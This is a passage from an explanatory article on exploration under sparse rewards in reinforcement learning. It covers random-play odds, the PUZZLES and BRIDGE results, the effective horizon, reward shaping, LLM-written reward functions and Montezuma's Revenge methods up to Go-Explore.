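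In Sokoban, random play has a 4⁻⁵⁰ chance of following one particular 50-move solution, or one in 1.3 × 10³⁰. The chance of solving the level is higher, because the player can take detours between pushes and often has a choice of which box to move first. But more time doesn't guarantee success as it does in a maze, since pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. A level has fewer than 3.8 × 10⁸ positions, so a computer could find the exact odds by tracking the probability of each position over the 120 steps. The first positive reward is much easier to reach than the solution. If a box is next to a target and the player is behind it, the next random move has a one in four chance of earning +1.

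Random play rarely reaches the flag in Mountain Car, in large part because each episode ends after 200 steps and the car goes back to the valley. Based on the equation for its velocity, the car needs about 0.00166 of energy per unit of mass to climb from the valley floor to the flag. A random action changes the velocity by +0.001, 0 or −0.001, which adds an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to this energy. Over 200 steps this comes to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 4% of what the car needs. At this rate the climb would take about 5,000 steps, so the car reaches the flag in time only if an exceptional run of random pushes happens to match the direction it is moving.

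Montezuma's Revenge has no comparable formula. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point to the results of DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of values. DQN never scored above zero in the game, even after 50 million frames of experience. This suggests that an agent rarely gets the first key by chance, though it isn't a measurement of random play, because an untrained network can happen to favour some actions over others.

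### Random play against trained programs

*PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) measured random play on 40 logic puzzles from a free collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. The agent pressed keys, which in most puzzles moved a cursor and changed the selected square. An episode ended when the agent solved the puzzle, irreversibly failed it or reached 10,000 steps. The only reward came at the end, and it was 0 if the agent ran out of steps. Where possible, the researchers chose sizes that random play could solve, so most of the puzzles were tiny. For example, the sliding-tile puzzle Fifteen had a 2 × 2 grid instead of the usual 4 × 4.

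They trained each algorithm five times on each puzzle, using default settings, and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes.

| Player | Episodes solved | Average steps when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 71.2% | 1,984 |
| TRPO | 70.8% | 1,773 |
| DQN | 70.2% | 1,999 |
| DreamerV3 | 62.7% | 1,334 |
| PPO | 61.6% | 1,604 |
| Recurrent PPO | 61.1% | 2,342 |
| QR-DQN | 56.0% | 2,754 |
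| A2C | 54.8% | 2,743 |
| MuZero | 16.0% | 1,808 |

No algorithm solved a larger share of episodes than random play, and four of them also took more steps when they succeeded. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, was the fastest. The averages leave out puzzles that an algorithm never solved, which inflates the average for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO never solved Guess, Towers or Unequal, though random play sometimes did. Counting these as zero lowers PPO's average to about 57%.

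These results show that frequent rewards aren't enough for learning. Random play solved the 2 × 2 Fifteen every time, in 54 steps on average, and PPO learned to do it in 3. Random play also solved every episode of Range, a puzzle about placing black squares, in 535 steps on average, but after training, PPO solved only 65.8% of episodes and DreamerV3 only 55.6%. A likely reason is that most of these puzzles end only when the player solves them, so a policy that strongly prefers a few moves can repeat them until the step limit, while random play eventually breaks out of such a loop. The results are from 2024 and nobody had tuned the algorithms for the puzzles, so they don't show the limits of reinforcement learning.

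The odds also fall quickly as puzzles grow. In Netslide, where the player slides rows of tiles to reconnect a network, random play solved every 2 × 3 puzzle but only 11% of the 3 × 3 ones. At the easiest settings meant for people, random play solved only three puzzles at least 10% of the time.

In these baseline runs, random play and every algorithm failed on five puzzles: Loopy, Pearl, Pegs, Unruly and Solo, which is Tatham's name for Sudoku. The Solo grid was only 4 × 4, but even a grid that small can be filled in nearly 17 million ways if twelve cells are blank. In the conference version of the paper, Estermann and colleagues added results for a human expert, who solved every puzzle and averaged 51.3 steps on Solo. The expert could reason from the rules, while the algorithms had only a single reward at the end from which to learn that rows and blocks mattered.

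### Removing useless moves and ending repetitive episodes

Many key presses in these puzzles do nothing, such as moving the cursor right when it is already at the right-hand edge. Action masking removes such moves from the agent's options. The mask in *PUZZLES* still allows moves that break the rules, as long as they change something on the board, so it gives the agent less information than a mask that permits only legal Sudoku digits.

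Masking nevertheless raised PPO's average success rate from 65% to 84% on the 31 puzzle settings that have results both with and without the mask. Random play without the mask solved 80% of episodes on the same settings. Masked PPO also took fewer steps, averaging 814 over all the settings it solved, compared with 1,604 for ordinary PPO. In Pegs, where the player removes pegs by jumping over them, success rose from zero to 34.9%, but Solo remained unsolved.

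Estermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to more efficient exploration, since the agent finds rewards more often when it can't waste moves. This is plausible, and the maze formula gives a small-scale example, where masking moves into walls cuts the average journey by about half. But the comparison doesn't include random play with the mask, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding rewards more often and how much from learning more from each one.

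Another way to avoid wasted steps is to end an episode when the agent keeps returning to the same position. Estermann and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3 on ten puzzles at settings meant for people, ending an episode once the agent had visited the same state more than ten times. Early termination raised the success rate from 25.2% to 31.6% when episodes could last up to 100,000 steps. When the limit was 10,000 steps, the rate fell slightly, from 26.8% to 26.1%.

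About half of the gain at the longer limit came from Sixteen, another sliding-tile puzzle, where the success rate rose from 23.5% to 57.0%. At the shorter limit, early termination cut Sixteen's success rate from 25.5% to 2.9%. Ending a repetitive episode frees steps for a new attempt, but it also stops some attempts that would have succeeded. The results don't support a general rule about which effect is larger.

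### When random play reveals the best action

To improve from random play, an agent needs some chance of reaching a reward, and that chance must differ between actions so that the agent can tell which ones lead to rewards more often. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this with BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments without chance events: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen set of video games and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They shortened some of the games to keep the number of states manageable, then used a program to record every state and the result of every action. The largest environments have tens of millions of states.

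The researchers used these tables to calculate the exact value of every action under the random policy, which is the average return if the agent takes that action and then plays randomly to the end. An agent that always picks the action with the highest such value would play optimally in 104 of the 155 environments. The researchers also trained PPO on each environment for five million steps.

| Picking the highest random-play value is... | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
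|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where this simple rule is optimal and in 29% of the others.

Random play is usually terrible, but it often reveals the best action because the values only have to put the actions in the right order. In a maze with a step limit, a random walk is more likely to reach the target in time from a nearby cell than from a distant one. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the best odds may therefore take the shortest route, even if the odds are poor everywhere. The rule can fail when the best route is dangerous for a player that moves at random. If a narrow bridge over lava leads straight to the goal, a random player usually falls off it, so a long detour has a higher value under the random policy.

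### The effective horizon

The right order is of little use if the values are too close together to tell apart. Laidlaw and colleagues account for this with an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. GORP builds a solution one action at a time:

1. From the current position, it lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes that begin with the actions it has already fixed, continue with the sequence and finish with random play.
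3. It averages the returns for each sequence, fixes the first action of the best one and repeats the process from the next position.

With k = 1, GORP estimates each action's value under random play. A larger k lets it look ahead past places where random play is misleading, such as the bridge.

If there are A actions and T steps in an episode, GORP tries A^k sequences at each of the T steps and plays m episodes of T steps for each sequence. The total is

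T² × A^k × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP has at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. GORP then needs A^H episodes to choose each action.

If the lock with 20 binary choices instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct choice until the first mistake, and nothing afterwards, GORP can use k = 1 and m = 1 for every choice. An episode that starts with the right option returns at least 1 and one that starts with the wrong option returns 0, so one episode per option is enough. H is then 1 + log₂1 = 1, and GORP needs 20² × 2 = 800 steps in total.

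Now suppose the lock gives the same total reward at the end of the episode instead of along the way. The returns don't change, so H is still 1. So a reward that arrives only at the end isn't necessarily hard to learn from, as long as partly correct attempts get more reward than completely wrong ones.

The original lock gives a reward only if all 20 choices are correct. After the right first choice, random play opens it once in 2¹⁹ attempts, so GORP needs about half a million episodes per option to detect a difference between the options. This makes H about 20, the full length of the episode, and the total about 400 million steps. All three versions have the same actions and the same sequence of correct choices, and differ only in the rule for partial success.

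Most BRIDGE environments are much easier than the original lock. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this environment in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound for a game of that length with three actions is about 10²⁵ steps.

A short effective horizon can still mean an impossible number of episodes. With Jumanji's cube, GORP would typically need at least 2 × 10¹⁷ episodes to reach a single solution from a full scramble. The cube has 18 actions and 18¹⁴ is about 4 × 10¹⁷, so H is about 14 or more, which is small compared with the 200 steps in an episode.

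### State counts as a predictor

BRIDGE can also be used to check whether the number of states predicts how hard a game is to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several theoretical bounds with the number of steps PPO needed in the environments it solved. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the environments in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation with PPO's step counts was 0.26 for the S × A × T bound for R-MAX, which grows with the number of states, and 0.81 for the bound based on the effective horizon.

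They also used the bounds to predict whether PPO would find the best policy at all. Predictions from the effective horizon were right for 86% of environments, and those from the state-based bound were right for 67%. PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time, only slightly less often than the state-based bound.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the state-based bound, which applies to algorithms that deliberately seek out untried actions, while PPO explores mostly at random. The bound was also slightly closer to the actual number of steps, typically within a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 31 for the effective horizon. But it can't explain why some environments are harder for PPO than others.

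The number of states also stays the same when the starting position or the reward changes. Yet a 200-move random episode is more than 10¹⁶ times more likely to solve a cube one turn from solved than a fully scrambled one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by adding intermediate rewards to MiniGrid environments, which gave 77 modified versions. A bound based only on the number of states, actions and steps predicts no change in any of them. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, a simpler measure that ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps did better, at 0.70.

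### A test with chance events

GORP works only in games without chance events, because it memorises a list of actions and must be able to return to the same position repeatedly. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to games with randomness in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified the 155 environments so that at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the modified environments, picking the action with the highest random-play value still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

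SQIRL, which replaced GORP, trains a neural network to estimate the random-play values, so it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. PPO solved 96 of the modified environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. This suggests that the same property helps all three algorithms.

The test isn't an independent check, because all three people who wrote the original paper also worked on this one. They also searched for the best k and m separately in each environment, so SQIRL's total is a best case. The effective horizon also doesn't account for the ability to generalise between similar states, which a solver for the cube or Sudoku needs because it will almost never see the same scramble or puzzle twice.

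## Controlled experiments with mazes and Mountain Car

The 155 BRIDGE environments differ in many ways, so it is difficult to tell why one is harder to learn than another. In a small task, researchers can keep the game the same and change only how the program explores or what reward it gets. They can also repeat each run ten or fifty times. This matters with sparse rewards, because one run may happen to reach the goal early and do very well while another with a different random seed learns nothing. Researchers also know that these tasks can be solved, because a short calculation finds the best route through a maze and a one-line policy gets the car in Mountain Car to the flag.

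### Why the car has to swing

The state in Mountain Car is just two numbers, the position x and the velocity v. At each step, the engine and the slope change v by the amount given earlier, and x then changes by v. The valley floor is at x = −0.52, the flag is at 0.5, and a wall at −1.2 stops the car on the left.

In a continuous-time calculation, full throttle to the right from rest on the valley floor takes the car to about −0.24, less than a third of the way to the flag. Full throttle to the left from there takes it to the wall, which gives it enough room to gain speed and pass the flag. The car therefore has to drive away from the flag before it can reach it. A single run to the left from the valley floor isn't enough, because the car climbs only to −0.81, and full throttle to the right from there takes it no further than 0.19.

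Without pushes, the car swings back and forth about once every 73 steps. A push adds energy when it is in the direction of travel and removes energy when it is against it, so pushes chosen independently at every step mostly cancel, and random play supplies only about 4% of the necessary energy in 200 steps. If the agent instead holds each random action for 10 steps, the pushes within each block add up. For small swings, the average energy is then about nine times higher, or 38% of what the car needs. Holding actions for 27 steps is best and gives about 17 times the energy. Holding them for 73 steps gains almost nothing, because the same push helps the car in one direction and slows it on the way back.

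### Changing only the exploration

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. The program explores as often as ordinary epsilon-greedy, but it repeats each exploratory action for n steps, where n is drawn at random with probability proportional to 1/n². With three actions, ordinary random play pushes right ten times in a row once in 59,049 attempts. Under the new rule, about one exploratory choice in 47 pushes right for at least ten steps.

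Both methods were tested on Mountain Car, with a reward of 1 at the flag and 0 elsewhere, and on a 23 × 23 grid with a single reward diagonally across from the start. The settings were otherwise identical. Holding actions gave clearly higher returns in both tasks, and the program reached far more of the possible states.

In another version of Mountain Car, random play reaches the goal quite often. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, used episodes of 400 steps and a random policy that always pushed at full throttle and held each direction for 10 steps. Episodes continued after the car reached the goal, and the policy spent an average of 32% of its steps in the goal region, so it must have reached the goal in at least 32% of episodes. For the car described above, doubling the time and never coasting would triple the average energy, to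 slightly more than the car needs.

Researchers sometimes make the task easier in this way for unrelated reasons. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies every action five times to shorten the episodes. This would also give a random policy about five times as much energy. Two "Mountain Car" results may therefore come from tasks that differ greatly in how hard they are to explore.

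Holding an action for several steps helps when the action stays useful. Dabney and colleagues expect this to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a maze whose path turns every few steps, or on a grid with mines that end the episode. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing the durations from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact. Its own method, which bases the duration on how unfamiliar the state is, did better.

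### Exploring with a map of visited states

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) plotted the expected return in Mountain Car for a policy with only two adjustable numbers. Over a large part of the plot, the return is constant, so the gradient is zero. They then ran TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, for 1,000 iterations with five random seeds. The policies wandered at random when they started from the usual values, but converged when they started on a slope.

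Their solution is to find a successful path before training the policy. The program builds a tree of the states it has visited, starting from the valley floor, by repeating three steps:

1. It picks a position and velocity at random.
2. It finds the visited state closest to that point and restores the simulator to it.
3. It tries an action from there and adds the resulting state to the tree.

The program can choose this action at random, or it can learn from earlier moves which actions lead in which direction. It can also pick a point in the goal region 5% of the time instead of always picking from the whole range. The table gives the average number of steps to the first success over 20 runs.

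| Points picked | Learned choice of action | Random choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| 5% from the goal region | 896 | 4,304 |
| All from the whole range | 929 | 4,448 |

Learning how the car responds cut the number of steps by almost 80%, while knowing where the goal was made little difference. The fastest version needed fewer steps than five ordinary episodes contain. The search works without a more informative reward.

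However, the program has two advantages over an ordinary learner. It can return the car to any earlier state, which usually requires a simulator, and it has access to the range of possible positions and velocities.

Morere and colleagues also prove that the chance of finding no solution in k attempts falls exponentially with k. They contrast this with a policy whose parameters drift at random, which may never reach a useful region. The contrast is weaker with ordinary random play, where the chance of failure also falls exponentially. If each episode succeeds with probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The theorem doesn't give the rate of decline, which is what matters in practice.

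### A planner with no reason to explore

A program that learns a model of the game and plans with it can explore even less than one that acts at random. Nuijten and de Vries tested this by comparing their full agent with a reduced version that has the same model and planner. The full agent prefers plans that it expects to earn a high reward or teach it something about the game, while the reduced agent considers only the reward. Both agents can recognize the goal but have to learn how to reach it.

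In the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs, the full agent spent 38% of its steps in the goal region and the reduced agent spent none. The random policy spent 32%. When none of the plans an agent can simulate reaches the goal, they all have the same predicted reward, so the reduced agent has no reason to prefer any of them and stays near its starting point.

The small difference between 38% and 32% is a poor measure of the full agent's skill, because the goal region contains a state that the car can't leave, so a random policy that gets there by luck keeps scoring. The reduced agent's result of zero is much better evidence that a planner needs some reason to explore. A version of cart-pole, where the agent has to swing up a pole attached to a cart, supports this explanation. Random actions bring the pole upright in half of all episodes, so the agent finds the goal without trying to explore,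 and both the full and reduced agents kept the pole upright for 89% of the tenth episode.

### Mazes in which distance misleads

When most attempts earn the same reward, a program can instead be scored by how close each attempt gets to the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed mazes in which this scoring fails, and used them to test their method, novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a program for ending up somewhere new.

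*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on mazes modelled on the originals. A small neural network steers each agent, using four sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. In every generation, 250 networks each get up to 600 frames to reach the goal. The best tenth survive unchanged, and the rest continue with random changes to their weights.

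The researchers changed only the rule for choosing the best networks. One rule used the distance to the goal. Novelty search used the average distance between an agent's end point and the 15 nearest end points of other agents. The researchers also tried their own method, Sugar Search, which scatters small rewards over the map and gives each one only to the first agent that collects it. The table shows how many of 50 runs reached the goal, with the average number of generations in the successful runs in brackets.

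| Maze | Distance to goal | Novelty search | Sugar Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 (17.6) | 50 (10.4) | 50 (11.7) |
| Hard | 0 | 23 (237.7) | 35 (153.3) |
| Super-hard | 0 | 14 (345.3) | 24 (280.4) |

In the hard maze, the agent has to move away from the goal first to reach it. Suppose one network drives into a dead end and stops 5 units from the goal, with a wall in between. Another takes the correct route but runs out of time 40 units from the goal. Selection by distance keeps the first network and discards the second, although the second is much closer to a solution.

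The landscape here slopes clearly upwards to a peak in the dead end rather than being flat, so measuring the slope more accurately would only lead the program there faster. Novelty search gets past the false peak because a dead end stops earning a high score once many agents have ended up in it.

One objection to novelty search is that it fails when there are too many different outcomes to explore. The runs above used at most 300,000 attempts, enough to cover a small map well. The same number could reach only about seven in every 10¹⁵ positions of a Rubik's Cube, and nearly all of them would be new without helping to solve it.

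In a maze, novelty search doesn't have to try every policy, because many different networks end at the same point. This depends on someone having decided to measure novelty by the end point. If novelty meant taking a new path, there would be 4⁶⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, sequences of 600 moves to try. Herel and colleagues also criticise novelty search for needing a distance measure chosen for each problem. Their Sugar Search doesn't compare agents with one another, but in the mazes it still rewards them for reaching new places.

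### Adding hints without changing the goal

Reward shaping keeps hints such as the distance to the goal but adds them to the real reward instead of replacing it. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policies are best. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′

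F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this for every game.

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason. When the discounted extra rewards are summed over a whole episode, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. If the episode stops after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, so the programmer has to set the potential of the final state to zero.

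For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells might get a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, with γ = 0.9. If the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, it is −4 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 5. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 then adds 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6.

| Route from cell 1 | Total extra reward | Goal reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|
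| Straight to cell 5 | 4.00 | 0.73 |
| To cell 2, back to cell 1, then to cell 5 | 4.00 | 0.59 |
| Between cells 1 and 2 forever | 4.00 | 0 |

All three routes earn the same extra reward, so the direct one is still the best. But the agent now gets information immediately, long before it has seen the goal. In cell 2, the extra reward is 1.2 for moving forward and −0.6 for moving back, so trying each move once is enough to tell them apart.

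Now suppose the programmer adds 0.5 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. Going straight to the goal earns 2.45, but walking to cell 4, one step short of the goal, and then going back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 3.08. The best policy therefore never enters the goal. In this corridor, any bonus above about 0.27 has this effect.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that a program will find it quickly. In the hard maze, a potential based on straight-line distance would still reward the agent for entering the dead end and penalize it for leaving. These rewards and penalties cancel out in the end, so a perfect planner would ignore them, but a learner that has never seen the goal may take a long time to find its way out.

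### Rewards written by language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the extra rewards. Most of their tasks come from MiniGrid. In DoorKey, for example, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. The language model received a description of the task and wrote a reward function, which PPO then used to train an agent for 3,000 episodes.

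One of these functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes, much as the corridor example suggests. Other functions got details of the game wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers for different actions.

In a second condition, the language model could revise its function up to three times. Each time, it received the results of a 500-episode trial and a warning about any problems, such as the agent collecting a lot of reward without succeeding. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

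| Task | No extra reward | First version | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom, six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The extra rewards helped a great deal in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to complete several stages in order. They made results worse in LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find a way across the grid. The DoorKey runs averaged 58.3% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 96% of this variation comes from differences between the reward functions and very little from the training itself, although the estimate has a wide margin of error.

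It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. The revision prompts included a list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. When the researchers gave the language models this list and a full description of the game from the start, the advantage of revising varied by task and model. They compared three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from better instructions.

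### Starting sparse and switching to dense

Extra rewards can be used for only part of training. Park and colleagues began with a reward only at the goal, then added a potential based on distance after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of the training period. They compared this with keeping either reward throughout and with switching in the opposite direction.

The results depend on when the agent switches from sparse to dense rewards. One test used a cross-shaped maze built in Minecraft, which the agent sees in first person. For one goal position, agents scored 70, 77 and 75 with three different switching times, compared with 58 for agents with the sparse reward throughout and 69 for those with the dense reward throughout. For another goal position, agents that switched latest scored 58, about the same as agents with either reward throughout. Quoting only the best of the three switching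 times favors the switching method, because each alternative was tested in only one version.

The largest effect was in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Park, Kim and colleagues had already published this result in 2024, in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Training with the sparse reward alone scored 0, and training with the dense reward alone scored 64. Switching from sparse to dense scored 66 at the two earlier switch times and 94 at the latest. Switching from dense to sparse scored 0 at all three times.

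Surprisingly, training first on the sparse reward helps, even though the agent learns nothing from that reward alone. The researchers believe that the agent explores more freely during this period and later benefits from the varied experience, whereas a dense reward makes it settle on a direct path too early. This is plausible for the mazes, where they also observed more varied routes. But they didn't test a simple alternative, such as letting the agent act at random for the same period and then switching on the dense reward, so it isn't clear that training on the sparse reward contributes anything.

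### New exploration methods in grid mazes

Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and direct where the agent explores. SIERL, the method in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026), sends the agent to the edge of the region it knows before letting it look for the goal. It scores a state's familiarity as N/(N + 1), where N is the number of past visits, and multiplies these scores along a path to estimate whether the agent can reliably reach a distant state. If the path has ten states and the agent has visited each nine times, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The agent therefore keeps practising long routes even when each part is fairly familiar.

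Experiments compared SIERL over ten runs with several other methods, including novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching states the agent has rarely or never visited. In corridors lined with one-way tiles, where only a precise series of moves leads to the goal, SIERL found the goal in every run. Novelty bonuses did about as well in the shorter corridors but worse in the longest. In a grid of four rooms, novelty bonuses were better at reaching the main goal, while SIERL was better at reaching places chosen at random. Every step carried a penalty of 1 in these tests, which can encourage exploration, so the results don't show how the methods would do with a reward only at the goal.

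Cho and Tran tested their substitute gradient in two grid mazes, a four-room grid and six continuous tasks. The method finished with the highest score, or close to it, in all nine. PPO and TRPO improved sooner in the simpler maze and the four rooms but levelled off at lower scores. When the researchers replaced the method's substitute rewards with random ones, its results in the simpler maze got worse, but they were still better than those of a rival method using the same random rewards.

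Novelty bonuses had mixed results in these experiments. They worked well in Sotirchos and colleagues' four-room environment, but Cho and Tran found that a similar bonus hardly improved on PPO in any of their grids. In Wang and colleagues' FourRooms task, a bonus cut the success rate from 27.2% to 6.1%.

Part of the explanation may be the size of the bonus. In a 5 × 5 version of DoorKey, Wang and colleagues got a success rate of 100% with a bonus weight of 0.01 and 14.8% with a weight of 0.1. No weight they tried worked in the 8 × 8 version. The agents also had different information, since Sotirchos and colleagues let theirs see the whole grid while Wang and colleagues showed theirs only a 7 × 7 section. A ranking of exploration methods from one small maze may not hold even in another small maze.

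### From small tasks to large ones

Success on a small task is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. The tree search of Morere and colleagues needed about 900 steps in Mountain Car and 1,100 in a pendulum task, which both have two state variables. In two tasks with four variables, it needed 15,000 and 17,500. A robot arm with six variables took only about 1,400 steps, so the number of variables isn't the only factor. But the search relies on finding a nearby state that it has already visited, and this gets harder as the number of possible states grows.

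Small tasks can also hide weaknesses in a learned model. Nuijten and de Vries's planner did very well on cart-pole, but when they put walls close to the cart, it failed in all six runs. Its model assumes smooth motion and couldn't represent the collisions. They also expect to have to adjust the balance between reward and curiosity for larger problems, because the value the agent places on information grows with the number of variables while the reward doesn't.

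Counting visits has a similar problem. In a maze of 100 cells, the agent soon visits some cells many times and others rarely, so it can use the counts to choose where to go next. An agent playing with a scrambled Rubik's Cube will almost never see the same position twice unless it undoes its own moves. Nearly every new position has a count of zero and earns the same novelty bonus, so the bonus does little to help the agent choose a move.

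## The benchmark record on Montezuma's Revenge

The first key in Montezuma's Revenge is on the screen from the start, but to reach it the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route at about 70 decisions, each lasting four frames of the game. With 18 actions, random play would produce one particular sequence of 70 decisions once in about 7 × 10⁸⁷ attempts. Many other sequences also reach the key, so the true odds are better, but the explorer loses a life if he mistimes a jump.

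The first level has 24 rooms and four keys. To finish it, the explorer has to collect at least three of the keys, save two of them until near the end, and visit at least 15 rooms. Researchers usually compare programs with an amateur's score of 4,753 or an expert average of 34,900. In 2019 the human record was 1,219,200.

DQN never scored in this game because its network had only zero rewards to learn from, and isolated random actions seldom produce a route past the skull. According to *Go-Explore*, general-purpose algorithms scored 2,500 or less even after as many as 22 billion frames of play, and none finished the first level. UCT, a planning method that simulates future moves in the game software, scored 0 because there were too many positions to search.

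### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

One remedy is a novelty bonus. Counting visits works in a small maze, but here the moving skull alone makes most screens slightly different from earlier ones, so nearly every exact count would be zero. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a pseudo-count, which estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens. A model gives the current screen a probability ρ, learns from that screen once, and then gives it a new probability ρ′. If the screen had appeared N times in n frames, the two probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), and solving for N gives

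N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.010989, N is 10. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus for this screen is about ten times that for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1,000.

Random network distillation (RND), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, uses two neural networks instead. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is small for familiar screens and large for a room the agent has never entered.

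RND raised the average score to 11,347, with a maximum of 17,500, according to *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Ecoffet, Lehman and colleagues, 2018). RND reached 22 rooms on average and finished the first level in one of ten runs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists 8,152 for RND. Different training settings might explain the gap.

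Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues published in 2020, has a bonus with two parts. One part compares the current screen with others from the same episode, and the other is an RND bonus that fades over training. Because the first part resets every episode, the agent still earns some bonus on the way to a distant room, however often it has been there. Agent57 also trains a range of policies that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards, and it learns which of them to use. It beat non-expert human scores in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Catacora Ocana and colleagues put methods of this type at about 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, roughly enough to finish the first level. MEME, a successor to Agent57, scored 9,429.

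### Detachment and derailment

Five researchers at Uber, including Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, suggested two reasons why bonus methods stalled at this level. The first, which they call detachment, is that an agent can lose track of a promising area. Suppose it starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, using up the bonuses along the way. It then wanders into the eastern maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers bonuses, but the path there no longer does, and the agent may have forgotten the way.

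The second reason, derailment, is that an agent often fails to get back to a place it still remembers. Bonus methods usually return by running the policy that got there before, with some random actions mixed in to find new places, but on a long route those random actions usually throw the agent off course before it arrives. If the route takes 100 exact actions and the agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it arrives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The Uber team offered both explanations as hypotheses.

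### Learning backwards from a demonstration

Tim Salimans and Richard Chen showed in 2018 that an agent can learn the game from a single recording of someone playing it well, so it doesn't have to find the route itself. Their program restores the game to a moment shortly before the last reward in the recording and trains the agent from there with an ordinary policy gradient method. Once the agent scores at least as much as the person did from that point, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier, and it repeats this until the agent starts from the beginning.

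The lock with 20 binary choices shows how many attempts this saves. If the program starts with 19 choices correct, it opens the lock in half its attempts. Once it knows the last choice, it starts with 18 correct and has only one new choice to learn. At about two attempts per choice, it needs around 40 attempts, compared with about a million when it starts from the beginning. This method requires someone to supply the first 19 correct choices.

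In Mhammedi and Cohan's implementation, the agent starts at a random point within a window of 25 recorded positions. If it succeeds in at least 20% of recent attempts, the window moves back; otherwise, it moves forward. At the beginning of the game, the agent has to succeed in 95% of attempts.

The agent only has to match the player's score, not copy the player's moves, so it can drop detours and find better routes. Salimans and Chen's recording scored 71,500, far above anything bonus methods had achieved, but that score is weak evidence about exploration because a person had done the exploring.

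### Go-Explore

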